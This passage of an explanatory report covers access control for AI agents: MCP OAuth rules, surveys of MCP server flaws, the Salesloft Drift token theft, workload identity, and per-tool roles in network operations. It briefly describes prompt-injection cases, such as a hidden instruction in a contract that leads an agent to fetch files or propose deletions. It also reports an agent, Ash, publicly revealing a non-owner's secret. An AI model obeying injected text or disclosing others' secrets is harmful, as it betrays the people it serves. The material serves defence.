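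Shapira and colleagues think prompt injection would remain possible even with an authentication layer. OpenClaw gives a similar warning about its per-sender setting, which identifies who made a request but does not authenticate anything else the model reads. Chen and colleagues separately propose that the router label text by its source and stop text from outsiders from changing the agent's configuration. This seems feasible for protecting a configuration file. It would be much harder for ordinary actions such as sending an email, because the router would have to determine which text led the model to propose the action.

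An owner's agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. The day after the email reset, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and revealed that the non-owner's secret existed. A check on role, tool and operation would have allowed the post because the real owner had asked for it. A rule that held posts until Chris had read them might have prevented the disclosure, if he noticed the problem.

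## The Model Context Protocol: how an agent gains access to a tool

OpenClaw's filter and the proposed router both control which calls may leave an agent. The service receiving a call also has to decide whether to accept it, based only on what the call contains. When an agent reaches a tool over the internet through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the call should include an access token.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. At first it mainly connected programs on one computer, and the first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anybody. Revisions during 2025 added OAuth, which lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The rules below come from the version dated 28 July 2026.

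### Client, tool server and authorization server

An agent application contains an MCP client, which maintains a connection to an MCP server. The server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* maps the client and server onto standard OAuth roles. The MCP client is the OAuth client, which makes requests on someone's behalf. The MCP server is the "resource server", which holds the resources the client requests. A third system, the authorization server, signs the user in if necessary and issues access tokens.

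One company may run both the tool server and the authorization server, or separate companies may run them. The specification doesn't define how the authorization server works internally, so an officer can't tell from the claim "we support MCP authorization" which users will get which scopes.

### From a refused request to a tool call

Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to check this month's invoices against the contracts in the company's file store. The file store has an MCP server that the agent has never used.

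1. The client sends the server a request without a token. The server returns status 401 ("Unauthorized"), with the address of a short description of itself and the scope that the request needs, `files:read`.
2. The client fetches the description, which names an authorization server. It then fetches that server's own description, which gives its identifier (the "issuer") and the addresses to use.
3. The client gets an ID to use with the authorization server. An administrator may have registered one in advance. Otherwise the client can use the web address of a document about itself, which the authorization server fetches and checks. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets a client register itself on the spot.
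4. The client opens the clerk's browser at the authorization server, where the clerk signs in and agrees that the agent may read files.
5. The authorization server sends the browser to an address that belongs to the client, with a one-time code attached.
6. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which can fetch new access tokens later without the clerk.
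7. The client repeats the original request with the access token attached. The server checks the token and runs the tool.

The client must also attach the token to every later request. The code in step 5 keeps the token itself out of the browser.

The model takes no part in these steps, so nobody can persuade it to skip the token. But the token doesn't restrict who can give the agent orders. If a stranger can write to the clerk's agent, as the non-owners could in the laboratory, the file store receives the stranger's request with the clerk's token attached.

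### Stolen codes and false destinations

An attacker who intercepts the code in step 5 could try to exchange it before the client does. A check called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. Before step 4, the client generates a random secret v and computes c = SHA-256(v), a fingerprint from which an attacker cannot feasibly recover v. The client sends c when it opens the browser and sends v only in step 6. The authorization server computes the fingerprint of v and issues a token only if the result equals c. An attacker who has seen both the code and c still cannot get a token without v.

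OAuth also has a weaker "plain" variant in which c equals v, so anyone who sees the first request learns the secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the stronger variant whenever the client is technically capable of using it. The client must also stop if the authorization server's description doesn't list PKCE support.

PKCE shows that the program finishing the exchange also began it, but not that the program is trustworthy. An attacker can begin a flow with their own secret and send the clerk the link. If the clerk approves and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker's address, PKCE will pass. To prevent this, the authorization server must check that the return address exactly matches the one the client registered and, when the client identifies itself by a document, show the user the host name the code will go to. The address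 check gives little protection if an attacker can register any address, and showing the host name relies on the clerk to notice a strange one on a page that most people click through.

### Codes sent to the wrong authorization server

An agent with many tools may deal with many authorization servers, and one of them may be malicious. In a "mix-up" attack, the clerk signs in at the file store's legitimate authorization server, but the attacker has tricked the client into treating this as a sign-in at the attacker's server. The client then sends the legitimate server's authorization code to the attacker to exchange it for a token.

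The July 2026 version addresses this with issuer validation. The client records the issuer's identifier before it opens the browser. When the code comes back with an identifier attached, the client compares the two identifiers character by character and must discard the code if they differ. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* also requires a client to store its credentials separately for each issuer and never reuse them with another.

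The specification recommends, but does not yet require, that authorization servers attach the identifier. If a server neither attaches it nor advertises that it does, the client goes ahead without the comparison. The specification's maintainers expect to require the identifier in a later version.

### Tokens for one server only

An access token works for whoever presents it. In a large company, one authorization server may issue tokens for the calendar, the file store and payroll. Without further limits, whoever runs the calendar server could try to access payroll with a token that the clerk's agent sent to the calendar server.

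To prevent this, the client identifies the tool server in a `resource` parameter, both when it requests the authorization code and when it exchanges it for a token. The authorization server can then record that tool server in the token as its "audience". Each tool server must check that a token was issued for it and reject any other. The payroll server would therefore reject the calendar server's token, even though the same authorization server had issued it and the signature was valid.

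The client's part is easy: it must send the parameter whether or not anyone uses it. The protection depends on the authorization server and the tool server. According to the Model Context Protocol security page, the parameter binds the token only where the authorization server supports it. A tool server that relies on an older authorization server may receive tokens that specify no audience, and its developers will be tempted to skip the audience check.

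### No forwarding of tokens

Many MCP servers connect agents to another service. For example, a server for Notion, a note-taking product, receives calls from agents and makes calls to Notion. The easiest option for its developer would be to forward whatever token the agent sent.

The specification forbids the middle server from forwarding the token it received to the upstream service. The middle server must get a separate token from the upstream service's authorization server, acting as an OAuth client. If the upstream service accepted forwarded tokens, it would bypass the audience check by accepting tokens meant for another recipient. Anyone who stole a token from the middle server could also use it directly with the upstream service.

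With separate tokens, the middle server still has two authorities, like Hardy's compiler. Such a server often uses a single fixed ID with the upstream service, whichever agent is calling, and one version of the confused deputy attack exploits this. Once the clerk has approved that ID for a legitimate agent, the upstream service might skip the approval step when an attacker's client connects through the same server. The specification therefore requires a middle server with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before sending the user to the upstream service.

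None of these checks detects prompt injection. If a contract in the file store contains an instruction to fetch every other contract and the agent follows it, the resulting calls carry a valid token for the right server with the right scope.

### Adding permission to write

The clerk now asks the agent to save a summary beside the contracts. The agent's token covers only `files:read`, so the server should return status 403 ("Forbidden") and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then start what the specification calls step-up authorization. It sends the clerk back to the consent page, gets a new token and retries the request a few times at most.

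The new request covers more than `files:write`. If R is the set of scopes the client has requested so far, and C is the set the server now requires, the client requests the union, R ∪ C. Servers need to list only the scopes for the current operation, so a client that requested just those would lose read access when it gained write access, and would have to request authorization again for its next read. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, points out that agents' tasks can run for a long time, across several systems, and may need more privileges as new information comes in.

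But a union never gets smaller. Suppose the same server also handles sharing and deletion, and the clerk uses the agent for a week.

| What the agent tries to do | Scope the server demands | Scopes the client requests |
|---|---|---|
| Read contracts | `files:read` | `files:read` |
| Save a summary | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` |
| Send a supplier a link | `files:share` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` |
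| Remove an old draft | `files:delete` | all four |
| Read contracts again | none, as the token suffices | no new request |

In the last row, the agent has returned to its original job of reading, and its token can now delete the contracts. The clerk approved each added scope for a sensible purpose, but nobody approved the combination for reading. The step-up procedure has no step for giving a scope back when the operation is over. Short-lived tokens don't help much, because a refresh token can usually renew the same scopes.

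The rule's inconsistent wording makes this slightly worse. According to one passage, clients should keep the scopes that users have granted, but according to the step-up procedure, they should keep the scopes they have requested. A client that follows the step-up procedure will therefore request a scope again on Tuesday that the clerk refused on Monday, along with one the clerk needs.

Prompt injection can also trigger a step-up. A hidden instruction in a contract could lead the model to propose a deletion, which the server would refuse for lack of scope. The real authorization server would then show the clerk a consent page in the middle of a legitimate task, and the clerk might well approve it.

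An authorization server can limit the accumulation by granting fewer scopes than the client requests, and a developer can have the client start fresh for each task. Research systems such as AC4A and Progent go further and set permissions for each task.

The first request can be too broad as well. If a server's 401 response doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic use. If a developer lists every scope the server supports, the client will ask each new user to grant all of them at the outset.

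### What the protocol leaves to others

Authorization in MCP is optional, so a server that accepts calls from anyone can still comply with the protocol. Servers that use HTTP and support authorization are advised, but not required, to follow the OAuth procedure.

Local servers, which run as programs on the user's own machine, should not follow the protocol's authorization specification. They instead take credentials from their environment, often an API key in a settings file. There is then no consent page or step-up authorization, and the key has whatever permissions someone chose when creating it. PocketOS's token for managing web domains illustrates the risk. A local server also runs under the user's account, so unless something confines it, it can read the user's files regardless of what its credential allows.

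The specification also doesn't define what any scope means. The file store's developer might put creating, overwriting and deleting under `files:write`, or give each its own scope. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes code that would let a server declare the scopes each tool needs and check them before the tool runs. This would make the link between tools and scopes easy to inspect, but someone would still have to decide which scopes each tool needs. The columns of an access matrix should be the server's tools, not its scopes, and the officer needs the developer's list of which scope gives access to which tool.

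Scopes also differ from roles. The clerk's role may allow edits to supplier contracts but no access to personnel files, while the `files:write` scope does not distinguish between them. The agent should be able to do only what both the scope and the clerk's own rights allow. The file store can enforce this only if it looks up the clerk's rights on every call. If it checks only the scope, the clerk can access personnel files through the agent.

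Some servers may not distinguish between users. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* cites work by Huang and colleagues in which servers commonly reused stored authorization for later tool calls, regardless of who made them. One user's request could therefore run on another user's authorization, even if the original login was correct.

### Letting the employer decide

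In the standard procedure, the clerk decides whether the agent may use the file store. This suits an individual with a personal account. In a company, however, each employee has to approve each server, the security team can't apply one policy, and someone has to revoke a departing employee's access one service at a time. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work agent by mistake.

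Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves the decision to the organisation's identity provider, the system, such as Okta, through which employees already sign in to their work software. Administrators list the approved MCP servers there and set who may use each, by group, role or other conditions. The sequence is as follows:

1. The clerk signs in to the agent application through the identity provider, and the client keeps the signed proof of login.
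2. The client presents this proof to the identity provider and requests access to the file store.
3. The identity provider applies the organisation's policy. If the clerk's group may use the file store, it issues a signed statement to that effect. If not, it returns an error and the client has nothing to present.
4. The client takes the statement to the file store's authorization server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token.

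The tool call is the same as before. The signed statement, called an ID-JAG, comes from a draft internet standard, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). The example ID-JAG in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, part of the documentation for the official Python library, names the user (alice@example.com), the client (finance-agent), the authorization server that may accept it, the tool server it is for, and one scope, `notes:read`. It expires after five minutes and can be used only once.

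The authorization server has to check all of this, and the library doesn't do it automatically. The documentation stresses that the server must take the scopes and the tool server from the signed statement, never from the client's request, because the client can put anything in a request. This also lets the organisation limit step-up. When the client in the example gets a 403, it still requests the union of old and new scopes, but the authorization server grants only what the identity provider has signed.

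The statement always contains a stable identifier for the user. It may also contain an email address, which the authorization server can use to find accounts that existed before the company turned the extension on. Linking accounts by email address is safer here than it was in BodySnatcher, because the employer's identity provider has signed the address, whereas ServiceNow's platform accepted an address that anyone could supply. The match is still only as trustworthy as the identity provider's own records.

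### Leavers, and other limits of central control

According to the extension's description, revocation at the identity provider takes effect "immediately" in every client. That is true of new tokens, but a token that a client already holds may keep working until it expires. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents shorter token lifetimes as the way to stop former employees from keeping access. In the Python example, the signed statement and the access token each last five minutes, so an employee dismissed just after the client obtained a statement could keep access for almost ten minutes. The word "immediately" would be misleading if the token lasted a day.

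The example includes no refresh token, for the same reason. Each time the access token expires, the client has to go back to the identity provider, which can refuse.

When the consent page is removed, the clerk no longer sees what access the agent is getting, so if an administrator gives a whole department access to the wrong server, no user has a chance to object. Most companies are probably still better off without the page, because people pay little attention to consent pages when they see many of them.

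The server's operator can also restrict access. Atlassian, whose servers support the extension, lets the customer's identity provider decide whether to allow access at all, then applies its own policy before issuing a token. The identity provider's log can show who obtained access to which server, but not which contracts the agent then opened.

The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and the first clients were Anthropic's Claude products and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Servers from Asana, Figma, Linear and several others also support it. The identity provider, client and server must all implement the extension, and it is never active by default. A separate extension covers agents that run with no user present.

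It also does nothing for a server that requires no authentication. Anthropic explains to developers that such a server never returns a 401, so the client never presents a statement.

### How many servers check anything

The two 2026 studies mentioned earlier measured how common such servers are. In the first, published in May, researchers at Fudan University and Central South University searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each an MCP greeting. The 7,973 that answered properly made up the sample. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

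Of the servers, 40.55% were open, 29.00% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so their share is less alarming than it looks. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

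The team then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, they kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, since registering a test program by hand with each of the others would be difficult. They removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 behind strict corporate access controls. All 119 remaining servers had at least one flaw.

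| Flaw | Servers out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Lets anyone register a client with any return address | 114 |
| Accepts requests without PKCE, or with the "plain" variant | 81 |
| Doesn't show the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Accepts a return address that doesn't match the registered one | 28 |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Uses PKCE with the agent but not with the upstream service | 12 |

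The remaining three types each affected seven or fewer servers. The researchers confirmed the flaws by hand and report 325 in total, though their counts by type add up to 335. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result.

The most common flaw allows the attack that PKCE can't stop. An attacker registers a client with their own return address, sends a victim the link, and receives the code only if the victim clicks the link and approves. The team stopped before taking over any real user's account. Seven of the nine vulnerability numbers the team obtained were for this flaw.

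The 119 servers tested, all of which had a flaw, all had open registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs. The sample excludes servers behind strict corporate controls, which may well be better run, so the result can't be generalized to all OAuth servers. The tests also predate the July 2026 version, which deprecated dynamic client registration. Servers may keep offering it for compatibility, so the flaw will not disappear quickly.

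### Why the second study found more servers without OAuth

*Exposed by Design*, published in August by an independent researcher, Nicolás Padilla, found that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth. The equivalent figure in the May study was 69.55% (the open servers plus those with fixed tokens or keys). The two samples are too different to show that things got worse over the summer.

Padilla drew on eleven sources, including FOFA, Shodan, code-hosting sites, software registries and directories of MCP servers, and confirmed 640 servers in four scans in July. A server counted as confirmed only if it completed the MCP greeting, and Padilla excluded those that returned authentication errors from the later tests. Only 414 of the 640 went through the full set of tests, and some of the others were dropped because they rejected every probe. A server that properly rejects unauthenticated clients was therefore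 less likely to be counted, which raises the reported share of servers without OAuth. The May study, by contrast, included servers that required a login and recorded the type of login.

The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Many of those were probably experiments. Two surveys taken a few months apart may have few servers in common.

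In the discussion, Padilla at one point calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", although some of those servers required a fixed token or key. In the paper's count for 21 July, only 106 of 464 servers, or about 23%, exposed tools without requiring any credential.

A long random key may be adequate for a server with one user. It is a poor choice when several people share the server, because they all send the same key, so it doesn't show who is making a request, and it usually isn't limited to a narrow scope or set to expire soon. Conversely, both studies count a server as authenticated if it uses OAuth but lets anyone register any return address, even though a stranger could still get into a user's account by persuading the user to follow a link.

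Both studies cover only servers that outsiders can find. They leave out local servers and those inside company networks, which may be most of the servers an organisation's agents use. An officer can learn more about a particular server by sending a few requests to a test copy. A tool call without a token should fail with a 401, and so should one with a valid token issued for a different server. A write with a read-only token should fail with a 403. If a user who isn't allowed to open the personnel files can open them through the agent, the server is checking the token's scope but not the user's own permissions.

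## Salesloft Drift: what stolen agent credentials opened

A tool server that passes all of those tests will still accept a stolen token. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens to read customer records at many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Drift is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. It connected to other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records and support tickets. Drift's customers had authorized these connections through OAuth, and Drift held the tokens.

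### From a code repository to customers' records

The break-in started months before the thefts. Updates on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* report that the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, between March and June 2025. The attacker downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the OAuth tokens.

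How the attacker got from GitHub to AWS isn't publicly known. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered either one, or why the tokens were in the cloud environment. According to a later summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, the attacker used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, then copied code and the secrets in environment variables (settings that a program reads as it runs). One guess is that those secrets included an AWS credential, which the attacker then used to enter AWS.

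Google's threat intelligence group dates the Salesforce thefts to 8–18 August in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from the Drift Email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

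Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure is not limited to confirmed thefts. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta among the 700 or more targets, although the attack on Okta failed. By then, nearly 40 companies, including more than 20 security vendors, had said publicly that the campaign had affected them.

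One of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline with events timed to the second. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce instance on 12 August and listed the types of record it held. Over the next few days, the attacker counted accounts and contacts, studied how support cases were structured, and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs.

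Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's language model played any part in the attack. The attacker did not have to trick the chat agent, because the agent's stolen credentials could be used directly.

### Why Salesforce accepted the requests

According to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, the incident did not stem from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. That seems right. The tokens were genuine, and each one proved that a customer had authorized Drift, but not that Drift was presenting it. This kind of credential is called a bearer token. Audience binding, the MCP rule that limits a token to one server, would not have helped, because the attacker used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

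The requests looked odd because some came from Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, and some from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A service that checks only the token would still accept them.

The identity provider Okta had set its Salesforce instance to accept requests only from listed network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) credits this rule with stopping the attacker, who had a stolen token for Okta's instance but used it from an unlisted address. Many companies don't set such rules because someone has to collect and test every vendor's addresses, and many online services don't offer the option. The rule would have failed if the attacker had sent the requests from Drift's own servers.

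### Shorter token lifetimes

Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which limit how long a stolen session stays useful. At Cloudflare, even a token that expired after five minutes would have lasted long enough for the export, but it would have interrupted the four and a half days of preparation unless the attacker could renew it.

The Hacker News reports that the theft included refresh tokens, so the attacker could probably get new access tokens when the old ones expired. Shortening the life of the access tokens alone would therefore have changed little.

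An authorization server can make refresh tokens harder to abuse by issuing a new one at each use and canceling the whole series if an old one turns up again. If Drift and a thief were both using copies of the same token, one of them would soon present an old copy and reveal the theft, but this could happen after the thief had finished exporting data. The server can also require the client's own secret along with the refresh token, which helps only if the thief lacks that secret. In a June 2026 breach at Klue, a market intelligence company, the attacker used stolen integration credentials to generate new Salesforce tokens, according to Expert Insights' *Klue Breach Exposes Salesforce Data*.

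### Tokens bound to a key

A service can refuse a stolen token if it also requires the caller to prove possession of a cryptographic key. One standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When the authorization server issues a token, it records a fingerprint of the public key in the token, h = SHA-256(public key). With every request, the client sends a proof signed with the private key, which someone who has only the token cannot produce. The proof contains the public key, the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service verifies the signature, checks that the public key's fingerprint equals h, and checks that the proof is recent and matches the request.

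David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift attack. Okta sells products that support DPoP. His claim depends on where Drift would have kept the private key. If Drift had stored a copyable key in the same AWS environment as the tokens, the attacker would have taken both. Keeping the key in hardware or a cloud service that signs with it but never releases it would have prevented copying. The attacker could still have requested signatures from inside Drift's systems, but only until Salesloft cut off the attacker's access.

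Another gap is that DPoP does not bind refresh tokens to the client's key when the client authenticates to the authorization server with its own secret, as a product that runs on a company's servers usually does. A thief with both the refresh token and the client secret could therefore get a new access token bound to the thief's own key.

### Narrower scopes

Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website contact the company. The first row below is a guess at what that job requires, and the second lists what the attacker did with Drift's credential.

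| | Contacts | Users | Support cases | Export jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A website chat agent's likely needs** | create, look up one | none | create | none |
| **What the attacker did at Cloudflare** | count all | count all, read some | read the text of all | create, delete |

If the credential had carried only the permissions in the first row, the attacker could have filed fake support cases and looked up contacts one at a time, but the main theft would have failed. Drift's customers could have applied this defence themselves, at least in part, more easily than the other three considered here. Salesforce's OAuth scope for programs is broad, but a customer can connect an outside product through a dedicated user account and restrict what that account may read. Cloudflare now advises companies to audit the access of every outside application and never to give vendors administrator accounts.

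This works less well if the agent needs to read old cases, for example to answer a returning customer. Its permission would then cover whatever people had typed into them. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers can paste into support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Until then, anyone with the permission "support cases: read" could also reach whatever those tokens opened, and no reviewer could have seen that from the matrix.

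The attacker evidently knew the value of such text. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce instance, the attacker tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the attacker got it but thinks it may have come from another Drift customer's data.

### A credential broker

A credential broker is a separate service that stores an agent's tokens and uses them on the agent's behalf. When the agent sends a request, such as looking up a contact, the broker checks it against a policy, attaches the token, makes the call and returns only the result. Because the token never reaches the agent, prompt injection can't make the model reveal it, and a person who copies the agent's files or environment variables doesn't get it either.

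Salesloft has not disclosed how far the attacker's access to AWS extended, so it is unclear whether a broker would have stopped the theft from Drift. A broker in the same environment, under the same administrators, would have held the tokens of hundreds of customers, and the attacker might have stolen them from there instead. A well-separated broker would have kept the tokens out of reach, but an attacker in control of Drift's application could still have made calls through the broker, making it a confused deputy.

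Even so, the broker could have refused bulk exports or limited records per hour, and it would have logged every call in one place. Isolating Drift's servers would also have ended the attack, whereas the stolen tokens kept working from anywhere until someone revoked them.

### Proving which program is calling: SPIFFE and SPIRE

The broker has to know which program is asking. Giving the agent a password for the broker would only create another secret to steal. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a program from what it is and where it runs. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. For the invoice agent, the process goes as follows:

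1. An administrator registers the agent with a SPIRE server. The entry might say that a program built from a particular software image, running under a particular system account on approved machines, gets the name `spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent`.
2. Each machine runs a SPIRE helper program. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
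3. The invoice agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password. The helper learns from the operating system which process is asking, then looks up that process's account and software image.
4. If these details match the registration, the agent receives a signed document containing its name. The helper renews the document before it expires.

Steps 2 and 3 are called attestation. The document is either a certificate, which lasts an hour by default, or a signed token, which lasts five minutes by default. An agent that uses the certificate must also prove that it holds the matching private key. The signed token is a bearer token, so a thief can replay it until it expires.

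With such a system, an intruder who copied an agent's credentials in June could not use them in August. But an intruder who can run code inside the registered program, or insert code into its image before the company builds it, still gets the program's identity. This is a realistic worry because Salesloft's attacker had access to source code and automated jobs on GitHub.

SPIFFE also identifies only the program. It does not show which clerk asked for the work or whether a supplier's email has misled the model. Either an outside service such as Salesforce has to accept the SPIFFE identity, or another component has to exchange it for an OAuth token. If that is an ordinary bearer token, a thief can still steal and use it.

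### Who can cut off an agent

On 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access tokens for Salesforce and the refresh tokens used to obtain new ones. Several other parties also had to act.

| Who acted | What they cut off | When |
|---|---|---|
| **Salesloft and Salesforce** | Drift's tokens for Salesforce | 20 August |
| **Cloudflare** | its own Drift user account and client secrets | from 25 August |
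| **Salesforce** | Drift's connection, then those of all Salesloft products | 27 and 28 August |
| **Google** | tokens for Drift Email | after confirming their misuse on 28 August |
| **Salesloft** | Drift itself, which it took offline | 5 September |

The email tokens stayed valid longer because Salesloft at first believed the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google's researchers advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft changed the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. It could not do the same for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, so those customers had to revoke the keys themselves at each service.

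Revoking a stolen token is of little use if the company learns of the theft only after its data has been taken. Cloudflare heard about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export. Zscaler, another security company, received its first alert about a week after the thefts ended. It revoked its token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point", its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons, but had deliberately left the token active to check that nothing still depended on it. It planned to retire the token at the end of August.

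Every agent therefore needs a named owner who knows which services hold its credentials, can revoke them without waiting for the vendor, and does so when the company stops using the agent. Periodic permission reviews can catch what the owner forgets, but a quarterly review could easily have missed Zscaler's token.

A 2026 incident involved an agent that probably had no owner at the affected company. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder in its AWS environment probably stole OAuth tokens from users of a product whose AI agents could act in their other accounts. Vercel, a web hosting company, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace account, moved on to Vercel's internal systems, and read some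 of the settings that customers stored there. As with Drift, someone other than the agent could use the tokens, and the data they gave access to could contain further credentials. Context.ai found and stopped the intrusion in March but did not learn until April that the tokens had probably been stolen too. The two companies' accounts explain how the permission arose more clearly than those from the Drift case do. One employee could grant it because Vercel's Workspace settings allowed it. An administrator can change such settings so that an outside application needs approval before it gets access to work accounts.

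## Critical infrastructure: roles that specify individual tools

Agents that help run a computer network need much tighter limits than the "Allow All" that a Vercel employee granted, because one misconfigured device can cause a regional outage. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, all of Microsoft, describe a system that sets permissions by tool, by operation within a tool, and by the values an agent may enter. The system controls more than 20 agents that work on network equipment in hundreds of data centres for what they call "a major cloud provider".

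These agents mostly investigate faults. When a repair would change a device, the agent hands it to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have written, reviewed and tested.

### Who writes the roles

The team that owns each tool defines the tool's roles in a text file in a shared Git repository. For example, the topology team owns TopologyService, which provides information about the network's devices and how they connect. The tool's file defines two roles. Topology-Reader can look up a device and query the network map. Topology-Writer inherits both permissions and can also update a configuration, except in environments whose names match the pattern `prod-.*`.

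To change a role, someone proposes an edit and the required reviewers approve it. The new rule takes effect in under 30 seconds. For the first three months, a central team managed the policies. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* explains that this arrangement tends to become a bottleneck because a central team doesn't know enough about hundreds of applications to write permissions for each.

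A team that joins the platform to use its tools can also write a custom role that combines permissions from several of them. The platform can assign that role to different kinds of identity.

An agent in this system never acts on its own authority alone. Each call carries a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and context such as the incident under investigation. The effective permissions are the intersection

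P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(context).

A powerful agent therefore gives a junior engineer no extra authority, much as with ServiceNow's role masking. However, the user must have an active session, which is awkward when a fault occurs overnight.

### The network operations role

Malik and colleagues give one custom role in full, NetOps-DRI, which the network operations team wrote for its engineers responsible for handling incidents.

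| Tool | Role it builds on | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| **TopologyService** | Topology-Reader | adds reading the status of a network interface; restricts `datacenterName` |
| **DeviceProxy** | DeviceProxy-Viewer | none |
| **WorkflowEngine** | Workflow-Reader | none |

The restriction is a text pattern, `^(dc1|dc2|dc3)-.*$`, which accepts only names that begin with `dc1-`, `dc2-` or `dc3-`. Without such a limit, an agent allowed to query devices could list the whole network, which would help an attacker.

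The pattern restricts only the agent's input to the tool. If a query about a device in dc2 also returns connected devices, some of those may be in dc7. The topology team would have to filter the results inside the tool to exclude them.

An allow pattern like this one is safer than the deny pattern in Topology-Writer, `prod-.*`. That deny pattern doesn't match an environment named `production-east`, so the update goes ahead. An allow pattern blocks any name its writer didn't think of. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that patterns can't express every restriction a team might want.

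### One call allowed and one refused

Say an engineer and an agent both hold the NetOps-DRI role, and the engineer asks why traffic in dc2 is slow. The agent proposes reading an interface's status, with `dc2-row4` as the data centre name. A program outside the model then makes six checks:

1. The engineer's token is fresh and the agent's identity is valid.
2. The required security group membership is in place.
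3. The role gives access to TopologyService.
4. The role includes reading an interface's status, which the network operations team added.
5. The name `dc2-row4` matches the allowed pattern.
6. The call belongs to an open incident and falls within the permitted time.

The call passes all six checks, and the tool runs. The agent now suspects the other end of the link and proposes the same operation for `dc7-row1`. This call passes the first four checks but fails the fifth, so the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the most specific reason for the refusal, without details of the other permissions. If it had proposed updating a configuration instead, the call would have failed the fourth check for any data centre.

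The program repeats these checks for every call. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends that each tool check the role and scope again itself. A tool that relies only on checks made elsewhere becomes the weakest point in the system.

### Boundaries, hidden tools, approvals and quotas

A permission boundary sets the maximum permissions a role can have but grants none itself. AWS lets a central team require developers to attach one to every role they create. The boundaries in the network system appear to work the same way. If the topology team added a write operation to Topology-Reader by mistake, NetOps-DRI would inherit it, but an agent with a read-only boundary still couldn't use it.

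The system also hides any tool that isn't on an agent's list, as the proposed router for OpenClaw could. But Malik and colleagues found that agents still regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, because the models hallucinated abilities. Hiding tools reduces the number of bad requests, and the system stops the rest by refusing anything not explicitly allowed.

An approval gate, like ServiceNow's supervised mode, counts as access control when the action is unauthorized until a person approves it. The system grants temporary elevated access for at most eight hours, and agents can benefit from it only through a playbook. Riskier writes to production need approval from several people, and agents are not allowed to start that process.

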